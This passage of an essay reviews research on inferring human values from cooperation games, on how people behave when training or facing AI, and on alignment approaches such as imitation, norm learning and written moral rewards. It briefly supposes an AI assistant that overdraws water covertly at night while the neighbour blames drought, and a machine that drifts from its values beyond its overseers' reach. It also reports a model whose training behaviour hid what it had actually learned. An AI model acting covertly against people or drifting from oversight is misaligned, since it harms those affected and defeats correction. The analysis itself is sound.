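Results from the third round also suggest that a fixed altruism weight is too simple. Participants who received help in the second round shared much more in the third than in the first, while those who received none hardly changed. Those who were helped may have wanted to return a kindness, or the help may have changed what they thought people normally do in this game. Seeing the bridge in use could also have reminded them that it was there. The machine learned only from the first round, so its reward function contains nothing about how people respond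 to help.

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure participants' beliefs or intentions. They also note that pay did not depend on how many soups participants delivered, so sharing lost them points but no money. A follow-up study could tell half the participants that they would play a single round and never meet the other cook again. If the gap between the groups disappeared among them, expected return would be a likely explanation. If it remained, a difference in altruism or in habits of sharing would be more plausible. An easier addition would be to ask participants how much help they expected.

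### Choosing between the methods

These methods differ enough in their weaknesses that combining them should help. For example, if Anna says she expects nothing from Ben or Cara, an observer who has watched her with both has much better grounds for calling her altruistic. The table shows what each method needs and what it may fail to separate when used alone.

| Method | What it needs | What it can still confuse |
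|---|---|---|
| Asking people what they expect | Honest answers, including about things that may never happen, and questions that do not change behaviour | Different motives that lead to the same choice under the same belief |
| Changing only the other player's payoffs | Control over the game, some beliefs known in advance, and people who care only about their own payoffs | Concern for the other player with a change of belief |
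| Observing people in different groups | Partners who behave differently, correct beliefs, and the same altruism towards everyone | Altruism with reciprocity or with a mistaken hope of repayment |
| Inferring changes of intention | Many rounds of each person's choices and those of their group | A change of values with a change of belief, a constant plan or random choice |
| Learning one reward function for a whole community | Many examples of typical behaviour, and a good choice of what to record | Altruism with expected return, and differences between individuals with noise |

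## Do people act differently when a machine is learning from them or dealing with them?

People may change their behaviour if they know that a machine will act on what it learns from them, rather than only record what they do. Suppose the village installs a machine that sets each household's water allowance by how much the household drew the year before. A family that needs 3 litres a day may start drawing 5 and pouring the rest away, to be sure of a generous allowance if someone falls ill. The machine would infer that the family needs 5 litres, or that it cares little about its neighbours.

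### When a choice is also a message

In a one-shot ultimatum game, refusing a low offer is good evidence that the responder cares about something besides money. It is weaker evidence if a machine is learning from the responder, because a refusal may lead to better offers later.

Suppose a machine offers the responder $2 out of $10. The responder expects n more offers from the same machine and thinks that refusing now would raise each of them by r dollars. A responder who wants only money should refuse if

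n × r > 2.

If ten more offers are to come, a responder gains by refusing $2 when the refusal makes the machine raise each later offer by more than 20 cents. If the responder sees only a 50% chance that the machine will react this way, the rise has to be more than 40 cents. If the later offers will go to other people, a selfish responder takes the $2, while one who gives those people's gains a weight of λ refuses if λ × n × r > 2, where n is the number of later offers and r is the rise in each, in dollars.

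The responder is now refusing partly to influence future offers. A machine that treated the refusal as an ordinary choice would infer that the responder would rather have nothing than $2, even though they might accept $2 if no machine were learning from them. To interpret the refusal correctly, the machine would need to account for what the responder believes about how it learns.

### Teaching a machine to make fair offers

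*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which participants accepted or refused splits of money proposed by AI or by other participants. Some participants knew that their answers would train an AI proposer. In all five experiments, these participants changed their behaviour to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves.

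*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The training group expected a follow-up session in which they would meet the AI they had trained. They refused more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group did, but about as many of the fair ones. The test statistics imply that the groups' acceptance rates for unfair offers differed by about 0.4 standard deviations.

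Refusing unfair offers could have been a sensible investment. The experimenters paid each participant 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, and promised 15% in the follow-up session. Someone who accepted everything would earn $3.50 a round on average, and someone who refused every unfair offer would earn $2.50. At the 5% rate, the refusals cost 5 cents. If all the follow-up offers came from the trained AI, it would have to raise its average offer by only 33 cents to make up for this loss.

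The second experiment, with 335 people, added a group who trained an AI that only other participants would encounter. This group refused unfair offers about as often as people who were training the AI for themselves. Both groups refused more than the control group, by roughly 0.7 and 0.6 of a standard deviation. A wish for better offers in their own next session cannot explain why people training the AI only for others refused more.

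Treiman and colleagues point out that participants may still have hoped for something in return, because they assumed others were training the AI for them too. The researchers suggest removing the follow-up session so that nobody could receive such a favour.

Another possible explanation is that some people refused unfair offers because they felt watched and wanted to appear principled, as people do in front of human onlookers. In every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about AI training, while the control group saw neither. Refusing was also cheap, since it could cost at most 15 cents.

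In the 2024 study, participants repeated the task after being told that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained AI earlier continued to behave differently. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. Participants might also have changed their minds about which offers were acceptable, or wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. Whatever the reason, a researcher can't recover people's original behaviour just by switching off the learner and observing them again.

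### Do people plan what they teach?

The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the team's university, WashU, Kool suggests that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers, and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by changing the machine's role. In three experiments, participants again responded to offers, but some were now training an AI *responder*. In a follow-up session, either they or other participants would make proposals to it.

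This reverses the incentive for someone who will face the AI later. By accepting $2 today, the participant earns $2 and teaches the machine to accept $2. In the next session, the participant could then offer it $2 and keep $8, rather than the $5 they could keep if it had learned to reject anything below an even split. A person who wants money and plans ahead should therefore accept low offers.

Participants refused unfair offers anyway, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train AI. The result is good evidence against selfish planning but weaker evidence for intuition, because someone who had thought carefully and decided that machines should insist on fair treatment would also refuse and accept the cost. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by varying how long participants have to decide, or by asking them to explain their choices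 to someone else before making them.

### Shaping a recommender

Many people train machines every day by using services that recommend music, videos or products. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether listeners change their behaviour to influence its recommendations. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657.

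Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. Before the second session, a third of the participants were told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and a third that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest received neither message. Separately, half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about the general population's taste. The music player chose every song at random, so different recommendations could not have caused the groups to behave differently.

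People's beliefs about the algorithm had a large effect on how many songs they rated. Those who thought it was tracking likes rated an average of 11.7 songs, and those who thought it was tracking listening time rated 6.4. The group given no information fell in between, about three ratings from each. Nobody had told the listening-time group anything about likes, so they must have worked out for themselves that ratings would matter less.

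Expecting personal recommendations also led listeners to give 3.6 more ratings, make 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song and click the player's other controls 6.9 more times. Songs played for about 18% less time on average. These listeners seem to have given up some enjoyment during the session to give the algorithm more information.

Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that information about the algorithm mattered more to listeners who expected recommendations. This fits less neatly with the idea that listeners were acting in their own interest, because the information should have mattered more to that group if people rated more songs only to improve their own recommendations. The researchers suggest that people may carry over habits from services such as Spotify. Participants who thought they were helping to measure public taste may also have wanted the measurement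 to be accurate, much as some of Treiman's participants were willing to train an AI for others.

The adaptation was at least partly conscious. After the experiment, 53% said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions. Nearly half described doing something similar on the services they normally use. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many of them, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

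### Why people exaggerate their differences

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models this as a signalling game. The platform first commits to a rule for turning a user's history into recommendations. New users then choose what to watch while the platform is still learning about them, and it bases its recommendations on what they watched. The history is a noisy signal because users don't always watch exactly what they planned.

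Suppose a listener values each folk song at 3 and each hit at 1. The platform plays a hit, and the listener expects ten more recommendations afterwards. If listening to the hit would lower the chance of a folk song each time from 70% to 50%, the expected loss is 10 × 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 4. This is more than the 1 the listener would gain from the hit, so the listener skips it. A platform that assumed people skip only songs they dislike would conclude that this listener dislikes hits.

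Haupt and colleagues show that users in this position exaggerate their differences from others. People with minority tastes consume more of the content that sets them apart, even when they don't like a particular item, and may avoid popular content they would enjoy. This happens even in a model where the platform and its users want the same thing. Users behave strategically because they have to communicate their tastes through their choices, and each choice also determines what they get to enjoy now.

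The researchers also surveyed TikTok users, and nearly 60% said they actively shaped their feeds. One pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy to get away from darker content. The survey relied on people's own descriptions, but Cen and colleagues' later experiment observed behaviour directly and supports the survey's main finding.

A platform can reduce the need for such signals. Haupt and colleagues propose, among other things, telling users that popular content will not affect their recommendations, so that the folk listener can enjoy a hit without worrying about what the platform will recommend next.

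### When the system changes

A platform can do well for a while without knowing that its users are strategic. If users send useful signals and the platform responds as they expect, both benefit. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) uses a repeated-game model to show that problems arise when the platform uses the same data for another purpose. Behaviour under one algorithm may not predict behaviour under another, even if people's preferences stay the same.

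A service that has always learned from likes might announce that it will now learn from listening time. If its users behave like the participants in the music experiment, they will then rate far fewer songs. A model that treats each like as a fixed sign of enjoyment would wrongly estimate that their interest in the music had suddenly dropped.

More data from the old system would not prevent this, because those data don't show how people respond to the new one. A more flexible model may not help either. Cen and colleagues give a case where a platform considers a wider range of possible users, which would normally improve its predictions. The platform ends up worse off because the users adapt to the change.

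A platform might try to avoid the problem by tracking something that users don't think to control, such as how fast they scroll, but this works only until they find out. Cen and colleagues argue that it can also damage users' trust, making them less willing to behave naturally.

The same problem would affect the machine at the well. If the village set allowances by household size, the family that had been drawing 5 litres to protect its allowance would go back to 3. A machine that had learned the family's needs from the old records would overestimate them and plan for a shortage that would not happen.

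### Playing with ChatGPT

A machine may also take part in the social dilemma. People may then act differently than they would with another person, because they may expect different behaviour from a machine and may care more or less about its payoff.

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the partner's decision. A person still received the partner's earnings, so generosity towards ChatGPT benefited someone. The games were the ultimatum game, the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt (where cooperating is best if the partner also cooperates but earns less than not cooperating if the partner doesn't) and a coordination game (where both players gain by picking the same option).

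| Participant's decision | Person decides for the partner | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most popular option in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Average amount returned in the trust game | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |
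| Average lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game | 4.12 | 4.17 |

An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), reports that average payoffs were 6% lower when ChatGPT was involved, in simulations that matched up participants' decisions. The loss ranged from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

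Two of the games help separate expectations from values. In the coordination game, even a completely selfish player wants to match the partner, so participants who moved away from the popular option were probably less sure what ChatGPT would pick. In the trust game, the trustee moves second, so doubt about the partner's move can't explain why trustees returned less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them.

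Rabin's model may explain this, because a partner whose decision was randomly handed to a machine has been no kinder than one who was forced to cooperate. Trustees also returned less when the partner had chosen to hand the decision to ChatGPT, perhaps because they saw less kindness in that too. Dvorak and colleagues found little sign that reciprocity explained the overall loss, but their index of reciprocity added the amount returned, which fell, to the lowest acceptable offer, which rose, so the two changes partly cancelled out.

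The participants' questionnaire answers suggest that both expectations and values influenced their behaviour. They considered AI less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and said they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other person.

These differences disappeared when participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. They treated the partner much as they treated people, although they expected many partners to use ChatGPT, and partners did so for about 41% of decisions. If participants had averaged their behaviour towards people and towards ChatGPT, about two-fifths of the drop should have remained. Part of the explanation may be that making separate decisions for a human partner and for ChatGPT encouraged participants in the other conditions to treat the two differently.

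### A label that makes no difference, and one that costs 18%

Two studies from 2026 changed only what participants believed about a partner, and reached opposite results. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had 236 people play public goods games in groups of three people and one computer program. They labelled the program as human in some groups and as AI in others. In each of ten rounds, players could contribute up to 100 tokens, then learned only the group's total contribution and their own earnings.

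The researchers had predicted that people would cooperate less when a group member was labelled as an AI, but they found no significant difference. Any effect of the label was probably smaller than 5 tokens. People responded mainly to how much the group had contributed in the previous round. The label also made no clear difference in a prisoner's dilemma they played afterwards.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied groups of three players who had to divide 12 points in each round. Any two players could make a deal that left out the third. All the players were people, but some were presented to the others on screen as AI. The analysis covered 2,234 participants.

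In mixed groups, players with an AI label earned about £0.73 a round and those with a human label about £0.88, a difference of 18%. The AI-labelled players were included in the final deal somewhat less often (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%), but most of the gap arose because they received less when they were included. Players with a human label who faced one opponent of each kind offered the AI-labelled opponent less from the start, with opening offers averaging 2.4 points, compared with 3.3 for the human-labelled opponent.

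The gap was similar in groups told that the AI was acting on behalf of a person (£0.148) and groups told that it was acting for itself (£0.160). Acting for a person should have made low offers less attractive to anyone who cared about people but not about machines. The estimates are not precise enough to rule out a modest reduction in the gap.

Low offers might reflect a lack of concern for AI, or a belief that it would settle for less. That belief could be self-fulfilling. A player who is labelled as an AI without knowing it receives poor offers from both opponents, and may accept one because nothing better is available, which would confirm the opponents' expectation. This may be why the gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds, even though the players labelled as AI were human.

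Mutzner and colleagues suggest that their label had no effect because players saw only the group's total and could not tell who had contributed what. Another possible explanation is that the rules give someone who cares nothing for AI much less opportunity to show it in the public goods game than in the bargaining game. A player in the public goods game cannot give the AI-labelled member less without also giving less to the two other people in the group, whereas a player in the bargaining game can cut one opponent's share without changing the other's.

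### Learning to trust a cooperative machine

People can also learn that a machine is a better partner than they expected. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 participants on how people choose between human and AI partners. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, also by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, gives detailed figures for two of these experiments.

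In each round of a trust game, a "selector" could keep 10 points or send them to one of two candidates, who then received 30. Selectors could question both candidates first, and they met a new pair each round. Some candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI.

When selectors were not told that some candidates were bots, they chose people about as often as bots, even though the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the people 11.4. The bots also wrote much longer messages. Selectors expected the bots to return only 13.7 points. Over time they became too optimistic about people, and by the last round they expected 13.7 points from them when the actual average was 9.7.

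The presence of bots changed what selectors expected of other people, apparently because selectors credited people with the bots' generosity. The real return from people had dropped below the 10 points that selectors could have kept, so an observer who assumed that selectors' beliefs were correct might mistake their investments for kindness.

When the bots were labelled, selectors avoided them at first. But the labels also let selectors learn how each type of candidate behaved, and the bots gradually became more popular than the people. This suggests that the initial reluctance came largely from low expectations, although selectors might have disliked bots but cared more about the extra points.

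*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found high cooperation with AI in a 234-person experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The continuation probability was 0.8, and by the earlier formula, a selfish player should cooperate if they think their partner is at least 27% likely to follow grim trigger. Participants who knew they were playing against GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, and could not talk to it cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%.

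With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with other people, though this gap was no longer clear in the last three games. Against people, an estimated 40% of participants followed tit-for-tat and 15% always cooperated, whereas against the AI, an estimated 40% always cooperated and none followed tit-for-tat.

The AI opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, so most participants never had a reason to retaliate. The results therefore don't show what they would have done after a defection, or establish that they felt more altruistic towards the AI. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge this limitation. Their chat data add another reason for caution, because participants almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out threats to punish in only about half the cases where the partner defected.

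### Different rules for machines

People may also hold machines to different standards. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US to judge how appropriate various choices were in the dictator and ultimatum games. They paid participants for guessing the most common answer, so the results describe what people think the social norm is, which may differ from their own views.

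Participants rated divisions of money as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when the person did. They also considered it more appropriate to refuse an offer from a machine than one from a person, but judged a refusal by a machine no more harshly than a refusal by a person. Dvorak and colleagues' participants had asked for slightly more before accepting an offer from ChatGPT, which fits these norms.

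A responder with such norms might accept $3 from a person and refuse it from a machine. An observer who combined the two choices would find them inconsistent or infer an average taste for fairness that predicts neither. However, Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference between responses to human and AI proposers. They suggest that their icons, which showed only the outline of a person, may not have provoked strong feelings about human partners.

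Norms also seem to vary between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States in one-shot trust games and prisoner's dilemmas. The Americans cooperated less with AI than with people, while the Japanese participants treated both alike.

### What could reconcile the findings

Much of the disagreement makes sense if people start with low or uncertain expectations of machines and revise them when they can see how a particular machine behaves. Dvorak and colleagues' participants received no such feedback. Jiang and colleagues' bots returned far more than people did, and selectors came to prefer them once labels made the difference visible. GPT-5.2 cooperated reliably, and a chat let people agree to cooperate from the start. The AI-labelled players in the bargaining game were ordinary people, so they had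 no unusual generosity to offset a bad first impression.

Expectations can't fully explain the difference, because trustees returned less money even after ChatGPT had trusted them, when they had nothing left to predict. Anwar and Georgalos also cite a study by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2021), which found that people expected AI to be as cooperative as a human but still cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. At least some people care less about a machine's payoff, or feel less obliged to return its favours.

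How much this matters depends on the rules of the game. People who care little about a machine may still cooperate with it when that benefits them, as in a long repeated game, or when they can't single it out, as in a public goods game. They have more reason to treat it badly in a one-shot game or when dividing a fixed sum. This explanation fits most of the results, but nobody has tested it by varying people's expectations, who receives the money and the rules in one experiment. It fits the bargaining study least well, because people kept making low offers even when the AI supposedly represented a person.

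A machine that learns people's values by playing games with them would therefore misjudge how they treat each other. It might underestimate their kindness after a one-shot game, or wrongly infer that they are unconditional altruists after a long game in which it never defects.

### Do people teach their values or their interests?

When people know that a machine is learning from them, their choices may reveal more about what they want over time. For example, a listener might skip a song they enjoy to avoid hearing twenty more like it, and a rule that counted only immediate pleasure would miss this preference. But the listener is still acting in their own interest. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of music services, who had the most to gain from good recommendations, increased their ratings by 4.7 when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 for infrequent users.

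People in the ultimatum experiments seem to have acted less selfishly, since they gave up money to train an AI that only others would meet. But what they taught the AI also benefits responders. Someone who wants machines to be fair and someone who wants them to be generous to responders would both refuse $2. They would disagree about an offer of $8, which leaves the proposer only $2, but the experiments included no offer above $6.

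People may also want their own machines to behave differently from everyone else's. Niszczota and Antoniou cite research on self-driving cars in which people agreed that a car should sacrifice its driver to save a larger number of others, but were unwilling to own such a car. People may therefore teach a machine differently depending on whether they expect to be its owner, its partner or a bystander. Treiman and colleagues' follow-up comes closest to testing this, because participants refused low offers even when a more compliant machine could have earned them more.

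People sometimes teach a machine things they would not defend on reflection. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately trained it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours.

Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn, so people had to guess what effect a refusal would have. In a stricter test, researchers would explain how the AI learns, raise the cost of refusing well above 15 cents, and have the same people train both machines that make offers to them and machines that make offers on their behalf. If participants taught the same standard in both roles and stood by it after time to reconsider, that would be much better evidence of a considered value.

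## What should a machine take from behaviour shaped by reciprocity and reputation?

Even if we knew exactly why people cooperate, we would still have to decide what a machine should do with that knowledge. People learned to share among others who could retaliate, gossip or refuse to help them. A machine acting on their behalf may face none of these consequences, and it may be able to do more damage than a person could.

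Suppose one household at the shared well has an assistant, a program that runs its electric pump. The assistant has observed the household and its neighbour follow tit-for-tat for years. It has correctly inferred that the household gives the neighbour's water half the weight of its own (λ = 0.5), and that the rest of the household's restraint comes from fear of retaliation and gossip. The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0 litres a day, but the pump runs silently at night, and the neighbour would blame a falling water level on the drought. The assistant could therefore overdraw every night without anyone retaliating or thinking worse of the household.

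The machine could copy the household's conduct, keep only the concern for others behind that conduct, follow the village's shared norms, or obey moral rules its designers write. The table shows what it would do under each option in three situations, with two versions of the designers' rules. In the last situation, the household loses the equivalent of 1 litre by bringing water, and the neighbour gains 3 litres.

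| What the assistant follows | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour overdraws every day | Neighbour is injured and can't reach the well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The household's past conduct | Holds back | Overdraws too | Has nothing to copy, unless this happened before |
| The household's concern for the neighbour | Overdraws | Holds back | Brings water |
| The village's norms | Holds back | Does what the norms allow, such as complaining to a village meeting | Brings water if the norms require it |
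| A written rule to maximise everyone's total water | Holds back | Holds back | Brings water |
| A written rule never to overdraw on a neighbour who held back | Holds back | May do either | May do either |

### Copying what people did

Machine learning researchers call the first approach imitation learning. Its attraction is that nobody has to specify what the machine should aim for, as Dale and Saad (2024) explain in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. Tit-for-tat also has merits as a way to behave. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) chose it as a training partner for a language model because it is forgiving, defends itself and is easy to interpret. The neighbour would know what to expect from an assistant that behaved this way.

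Retaliation becomes harder to defend when machines carry it out. Suppose the neighbour also has a tit-for-tat assistant, and a faulty gauge makes one assistant overdraw. The other retaliates the next day, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns. Each household then averages 2.5 litres a day instead of 3 until somebody intervenes. Two people might talk it over, but an assistant that has only a record of the water drawn can't learn how they would do that.

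It is also unclear what an assistant should copy when circumstances change. The household held back with a considerate neighbour largely because overdrawing would have left it with less water later. In laboratory games, many people stop cooperating in a round they know to be the last. An assistant that also copied this pattern would start overdrawing as soon as the neighbour could no longer retaliate. The household's record can't show which pattern to copy, because the household never had a silent pump that would have let it overdraw unnoticed.

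### Keeping the concern and dropping the strategy

A machine that learns people's aims as well as their moves can pursue those aims in situations the people never faced. Dale and Saad note that inverse reinforcement learning can therefore produce machines that outperform the people they learned from, which imitation can't do.

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) make a similar case about children in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*. Children can't learn morality by copying adults case by case, because they will face people and choices they have never seen an adult deal with. In the model, a child infers how much weight adults give to the welfare of different people, such as relatives, friends and strangers, and applies those weights to new cases. An assistant that learned this way would bring water to the injured neighbour, even if the household had never faced such a choice and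 the neighbour could do nothing in return. The household values the neighbour's 3 litres as much as 1.5 litres of its own, which is more than the 1 litre it loses by helping.

But when the other player can't retaliate, someone with λ = 0.5 defects on a cooperator and cooperates with a defector. The assistant would therefore take water from a considerate neighbour and give way to a greedy one.

The household never behaved like this, because fear of retaliation made up for the concern it lacked. If the assistant drops the household's strategic motives, the neighbour loses the protection they gave and gets nothing instead of 3 litres a day. This is the main objection to keeping only the concern, and it applies even though the assistant has measured that concern correctly.

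A weight above two-thirds would solve the problem in this game, but the assistant did not find one in the household. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe two ways people revise their weights. They move towards the values of people they care about, and they adjust their general principles to fit their feelings about particular individuals. A household that cares little about newcomers might become fond of one and then give all newcomers more weight. This could explain how concern for others widens over time. The assistant's designers would still not know how far to widen it, or whether they may do so for a household that hasn't changed its mind.

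### If reciprocity is a value in itself

The argument so far assumed that everything except altruism was strategic. But some people return kindness and resent unfairness even when they gain nothing by it, as in Rabin's model. If the household is like this, an assistant that discards the household's reciprocity discards something the household values. Suppose a neighbour once helped the household dig out the well after a flood and has since moved away. The household may still want to repay the favour, but an assistant that treated all reciprocity as strategy would see no reason to do so.

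A better version of this approach would keep whatever the household would still do if its actions had no later consequences for it. That would bring back gratitude, but also resentment. The household might want to punish an overdrawing neighbour even if doing so left it worse off. Its past behaviour would not show whether it endorses that wish as fair or regards it as spite and would rather not act on it. The assistant could ask. Similarly, Dale and Saad suggest training machines to seek a human overseer's approval before acting on high-stakes decisions.

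There is also a practical reason to drop retaliation here. When the household retaliated, the neighbour noticed and had a reason to stop overdrawing. If an assistant retaliates silently at night and the neighbour blames the drought, the neighbour has no such reason.

Gratitude may do little for people who depend on the machine, because players in Rabin's model don't repay forced cooperation with kindness. If the assistant became so powerful that the neighbour had no choice but to hold back, reciprocity alone would give the assistant no reason to do the same.

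### Does it matter that these motives evolved?

Some philosophers would drop retaliation because of where the wish to retaliate comes from. In an evolutionary debunking argument, they argue that a value is unjustified because natural selection, which doesn't track moral truth, shaped it. Dale and Saad compare this to learning that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

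Dale and Saad cite an argument of this kind by Wiegman against retribution, and one by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer against egoism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think their argument doesn't undermine impartial benevolence. Together, these arguments favour an assistant that cares about both households equally and never takes revenge. The simulations by McAvoy and colleagues fit the causal part of these arguments, since they suggest that a concern for fairness can spread because it benefits those who have it.

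The argument is hard to stop there, because natural selection presumably also shaped sympathy and parents' love for their children. Dale and Saad describe a machine that accepts a debunking argument against tribal bias and goes on to discard people's special concern for friends and family. They argue that a capable machine will come across debunking arguments and may change its values in response, though they don't claim that these arguments succeed, and they mention philosophers who reject them for threatening too many other beliefs. They would rather a machine changed its values too little than too much, because overseers can correct a machine that is slow to change but may get no chance to undo a catastrophe.

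As one safeguard, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common-sense morality. The parliament would act only if most or all members agreed. This could stop an assistant from cutting off a neighbour because of one clever argument. They concede that the idea is less attractive where inaction is dangerous. A drought may be such a case, since a neighbour could run out of water while the parliament was deadlocked.

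Other alignment researchers propose to define human values as the preferences that humans evolved, including the compromises that let unrelated people live together, and to have machines work out the details through evolutionary psychology. Fairness is then part of what the machine should learn *because* it evolved. They see the machine as a tool with no survival of its own to protect, so it would have no reason to retaliate on its own account. Evolutionary psychology also helps to identify preferences that no longer serve people well, such as a taste for sugar, but it doesn't settle what to do about them. For that, supporters of the proposal appeal to what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

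Supporters of the evolutionary definition and debunkers accept much the same history, so that history alone can't be used to settle their disagreement. It may explain why the household wants to punish a greedy neighbour, but a household that fully understood the explanation would still have to decide whether to do it. The supporters intend their definition only as a description of what people value. The debunkers' argument needs the further premise that a value is worth keeping only if it came from a process that tracks the truth, which many philosophers dispute.

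### Learning the rules that people share

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should aim to meet the standards that suit its social role, rather than private preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Preferences still matter as evidence. When companies train a language model on human ratings, for example, the raters usually apply a standard, judging which answer is more helpful or less harmful rather than which they would personally enjoy.

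For a general assistant, the standard would include respecting the user's values and choices, respecting other people's interests, and refusing to harm those people directly. The assistant at the well would therefore try to get the household the water it wants, within limits that the neighbour has also accepted.

The best argument for this approach is that people can agree on rules without agreeing on how much everyone's welfare counts. Good rules can make cooperation worthwhile even for self-interested people. The machine also has less to learn, because how much water each household may draw in a drought is simpler than how much every villager cares about every other.

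*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) shows how a newcomer could learn such rules. In the simulation, agents gather apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Possible rules include a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory, and a duty for cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. The newcomer assumes that the others pursue their own interests but may all be following the same rules. If many of them give up an obvious benefit in the same way, the newcomer becomes more confident in a rule that would explain their behaviour.

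The same reasoning would apply to the well. Suppose the assistant starts with a 10% belief that the village has a rule against overdrawing in a drought. It expects a household to hold back on 95% of days if there is a rule and on 50% if there isn't. Each time it sees a household hold back, the odds that the rule exists nearly double. After five such observations its belief rises to 73%, and after ten to 99%.

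Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents learned norms from orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn them by trial and error from punishment. The norms also survived as newcomers replaced experienced agents. Newcomers assume that everyone knows the norms, so they don't have to infer what each of the others believes, a step that makes inference so hard in other approaches.

The newcomers' model of other agents leaves out fear of retaliation, so they could mistake restraint that comes from tit-for-tat for obedience to a rule. At the well, this mistake would be fairly harmless, since the assistant would keep to a fair share even when nobody could retaliate. It would be more harmful if the neighbours had retaliated so regularly that the assistant inferred a duty to punish.

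A more serious objection is that the rules people follow may be bad ones. A village might allow newcomers only half a share, and the newcomers might comply because they have no choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many norms are oppressive. They want standards that people could justify to everyone affected, so a machine can't find these standards just by watching what people do.

People may also fail to agree on rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a machine could follow rules that people *would* agree to, and that disagreement does little harm where machines hardly affect outsiders. They accept that disagreement is more dangerous where machines seriously harm others, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the well is such a case. The household with the fastest pump has the least to gain from negotiating, so the village would do better to settle its rules before anyone installs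 a fast pump.

### Writing the morality in

Tennant and colleagues write moral rewards explicitly and train a model on them instead of inferring values from behaviour. They argue that human ratings are expensive, may come from unrepresentative people, and leave the resulting values hidden, whereas anyone can read and dispute a written reward.

They trained Gemma 2, a small open language model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the neighbours' payoffs, except that exploiting a cooperator earned 4 instead of 5. The table shows what the model learned when its partner played tit-for-tat.

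| Reward in each round | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
| A penalty of 3 for defecting on a partner who cooperated in the previous round | Almost never to do so, and to cooperate in general |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Its own points, minus the same penalty | To cooperate about half the time, while avoiding defecting on a cooperator |

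The selfish model earned few points, even though it was trained only to earn them. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation would have earned it 3 points a round, while steady defection earned only 1 after the first round. The model probably defected because training rewarded each move only with that round's points. Further training could also reverse the selfishness. Models trained on their own points for the first half and on a moral reward for the second half later played much like models trained only on the moral reward.

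Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games. The model trained only on the penalty still almost never defected on a cooperator. The model trained on total points cooperated whatever its partner had done, even in a game where defecting would have raised the total. It may have learned to cooperate without learning to raise the total, which was the reason to cooperate in training. If so, its good behaviour in training didn't show the designers what it had learned, even though they knew the reward exactly. The models' learning was also narrow, since their behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two labels used for the moves in training.

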